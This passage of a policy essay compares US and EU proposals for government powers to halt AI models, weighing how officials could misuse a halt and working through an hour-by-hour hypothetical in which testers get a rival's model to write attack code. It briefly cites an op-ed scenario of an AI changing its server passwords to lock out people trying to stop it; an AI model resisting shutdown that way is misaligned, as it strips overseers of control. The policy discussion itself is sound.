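In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British safeguards (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, remained unpersuaded, telling the BBC in December that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could …'*, 2026).

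### What the rules would do about each kind of abuse

Neither the two US bills nor Article 93 of the EU AI Act requires the overseer to test a halted developer's rivals for the same flaw or to explain why it spared them. The table compares all three against the main ways an overseer could misuse a halt.

| Abuse | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the threshold around one firm | Slows: needs a public rule | Slows: officials can only raise it, with 180 days' delay | Slows: the Commission can designate a single model, but must use listed criteria |
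| Testing one firm harder | Ignores | Slows: outside verifiers assess all the largest developers | Slows: the Commission must give reasons when it demands access to a model |
| Sparing a rival with the same flaw | Ignores, and sometimes requires it | Ignores, except for verifiers' warnings | Ignores, leaving it to the courts |
| Timing a halt to help a rival | Slows: an incident must come first | Slows: the danger must be present or impending | Slows: the developer normally gets a hearing first |
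| Demanding favors for lifting a halt | Ignores | Slows: the order must state the conditions | Slows: binding promises need a formal decision |
| Letting chosen customers keep access | Ignores | Ignores: an order may cover only particular people | Ignores |
| Threatening a firm without an order | Ignores | Slows: the developer could sue over some informal restrictions | Ignores |
| Trying again under another law | Ignores | Blocks, if officials give the same reason | Ignores: member states keep their national security powers |

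### How much power should the overseer have?

Some people oppose giving officials any power to halt AI. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), describes a scenario in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A legal order to the developer would achieve little by then. The risk of favoritism is another reason to withhold the power, since officials could use it against some firms and spare others.

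Officials halted Anthropic's models in June without an AI halt statute, so leaving the law alone keeps a power with almost no safeguards. Opponents of a halt power would also have to persuade Congress to remove the existing powers, as the exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act would partly do. A very narrow statute that applies only after a model has caused deaths or heavy losses would be a more practical version of their position. It would be hard to abuse because outsiders could check whether the harm had happened, but officials could not use it to prevent that harm.

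The Center for American Progress wants any power to block a model to be temporary, whichever law officials use, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. It worries that a president could block one company's model while allowing one from a competitor his family had invested in. Disclosure and court review would help prevent that. An override would help less, because under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto. Having halts expire unless Congress votes to extend them would be a stronger check.

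Others think delay is the greater danger. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system might need days to persuade that company to act. The paper calls for governments to be able to stop several companies at once. That would also make it easier to treat firms alike, so speed and fairness do not always conflict. They do when a safeguard has to come before the order, but many safeguards can come afterwards.

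### Safeguards the bills leave out or weaken

Published criteria do not delay action in an emergency, because officials write them beforehand. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to apply any published testing methods before making a finding, but does not require the secretary to publish any. Criteria can miss a new kind of danger, or be so strict that every model fails them. Officials could detect the second problem by testing the criteria on all the leading models before adopting them.

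A written comparison would address favoritism most directly. The overseer would name the models most similar to the halted one, test them with the same effort, and either act on them or explain why not. For public models this might take a day, since Anthropic did something similar with at least eight models in June. The overseer could make the comparison after ordering the halt, to avoid delaying it. For unreleased models, the overseer would need a legal right of access. An overseer who wanted to help a favored firm could choose the wrong models to compare, so the halted developer should be able to name some. The results should stay confidential until the rivals have fixed any flaw, or they would show criminals which models to attack.

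Recusal stops officials who own shares in a rival from making the decision, and it takes minutes if they have already declared their investments. It does not address political hostility, and a small agency may have few experts to spare. The main federal conflict-of-interest law also exempts the President, who may have the most influence.

A separate body could confirm the order before it takes effect or soon after. Under US surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorize emergency surveillance at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court has historically approved nearly every application, which suggests this safeguard could fail in the same way, because judges or experts who hear only from the government tend to agree with it. Unlike a surveillance target, a halted developer already knows about the order, so the reviewers could hear from both sides.

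Automatic expiry does not delay the start of a halt, but 45 days is a long time in a fast-moving market. In the earlier example with a three-month doubling time, a 45-day halt on one developer's research gives the other a lead of about 41 percent. A further 90 days increases the lead to nearly threefold. A first deadline of seven days would limit the lead to about 5 percent. The danger may last longer than a week, so the overseer needs to be able to renew the order, but may come to do so routinely.

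Fixed conditions for lifting a halt order make it harder for officials to demand political favors from the developer, but only if an outsider can tell whether the developer has met them. "Fewer than one dangerous answer in 1,000 attempts" is a usable condition, while "safeguards satisfactory to the secretary" would leave the secretary just as able to demand favors in exchange for approval.

Publishing the record later does not slow an order. It would deter officials who expect to still be in public life when it comes out, but it would not bring back the customers the developer had lost. AIG named its counterparties only when it was too late to change the terms. The published record should include decisions not to halt a firm.

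### A hypothetical halt, hour by hour

Suppose a country combines the best of these rules. The overseer must give notice where possible, compare the halted model with its rivals, and get a three-person panel to confirm the order within a week. One Monday at 9 a.m., a developer called Norwood reports that the newest public model from its competitor, Calder, will write working code to attack water treatment plants.

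| Time since the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The overseer records that the complaint came from a competitor. An official who owns Norwood shares steps aside. |
| Hours 1–4 | Government testers get the attack code in 16 of 20 attempts. |
| Hour 4 | The overseer shows Calder the evidence and gives it four hours to respond. |
| Hour 8 | Calder's fix blocks Norwood's prompts, but reworded ones still work in 7 of 20 attempts. |
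| Hour 9 | The overseer orders Calder to block this type of code and leaves the rest of the model available. The order will end when Calder's model passes 3,000 varied attempts without a failure. |
| Hours 9–33 | The testers try the three most similar models. Norwood's own model gives the code in 9 of 20 attempts. The other two never do. |
| Hours 34–38 | Norwood gets the same four hours as Calder. Its fix holds in 20 new attempts, so the overseer decides not to issue an order. |
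| Hour 72 | The panel confirms the order against Calder but rejects the decision on Norwood. The overseer then gives Norwood the same order. |
| Day 5 | Calder passes the 3,000 attempts and the overseer lifts its order. Norwood passes a day later. |
| Day 30 | The overseer publishes the file, without the prompts that worked. |

The panel objected to the number of tests. If a model passes 3,000 independent attempts, we can be about 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. After 20 clean attempts, the rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The overseer had asked far more of Calder than of Norwood, perhaps without meaning to. Someone reading the two announcements would have learned only that both companies had fixed the problem. The two other rivals had also passed only 20 attempts, so the panel would have good reason to ask for more tests on them.

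Giving notice delayed the order against Calder by about five hours, though the overseer could have skipped it if criminals had already been using the code. The comparison and the panel added no delay. The FRONTIER Act would allow the first order if the attack threatened enough people or property, but would not require the comparison or the panel. The AI Kill Switch Act would not allow the order, because nobody had yet used the code outside a test.

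Under these rules, an overseer could still protect a favored firm by never opening a case. The testers looked at Norwood's model only because the overseer had halted Calder's. If an outsider had reported Norwood first, the overseer could have ignored the report, and without a halt order no comparison would have begun. To prevent this, the law would have to require a written decision, within days, on every credible report of a serious flaw or incident, including reports the overseer chose not to act on. Such a law would have required officials to write a decision about OpenAI in July 2026.
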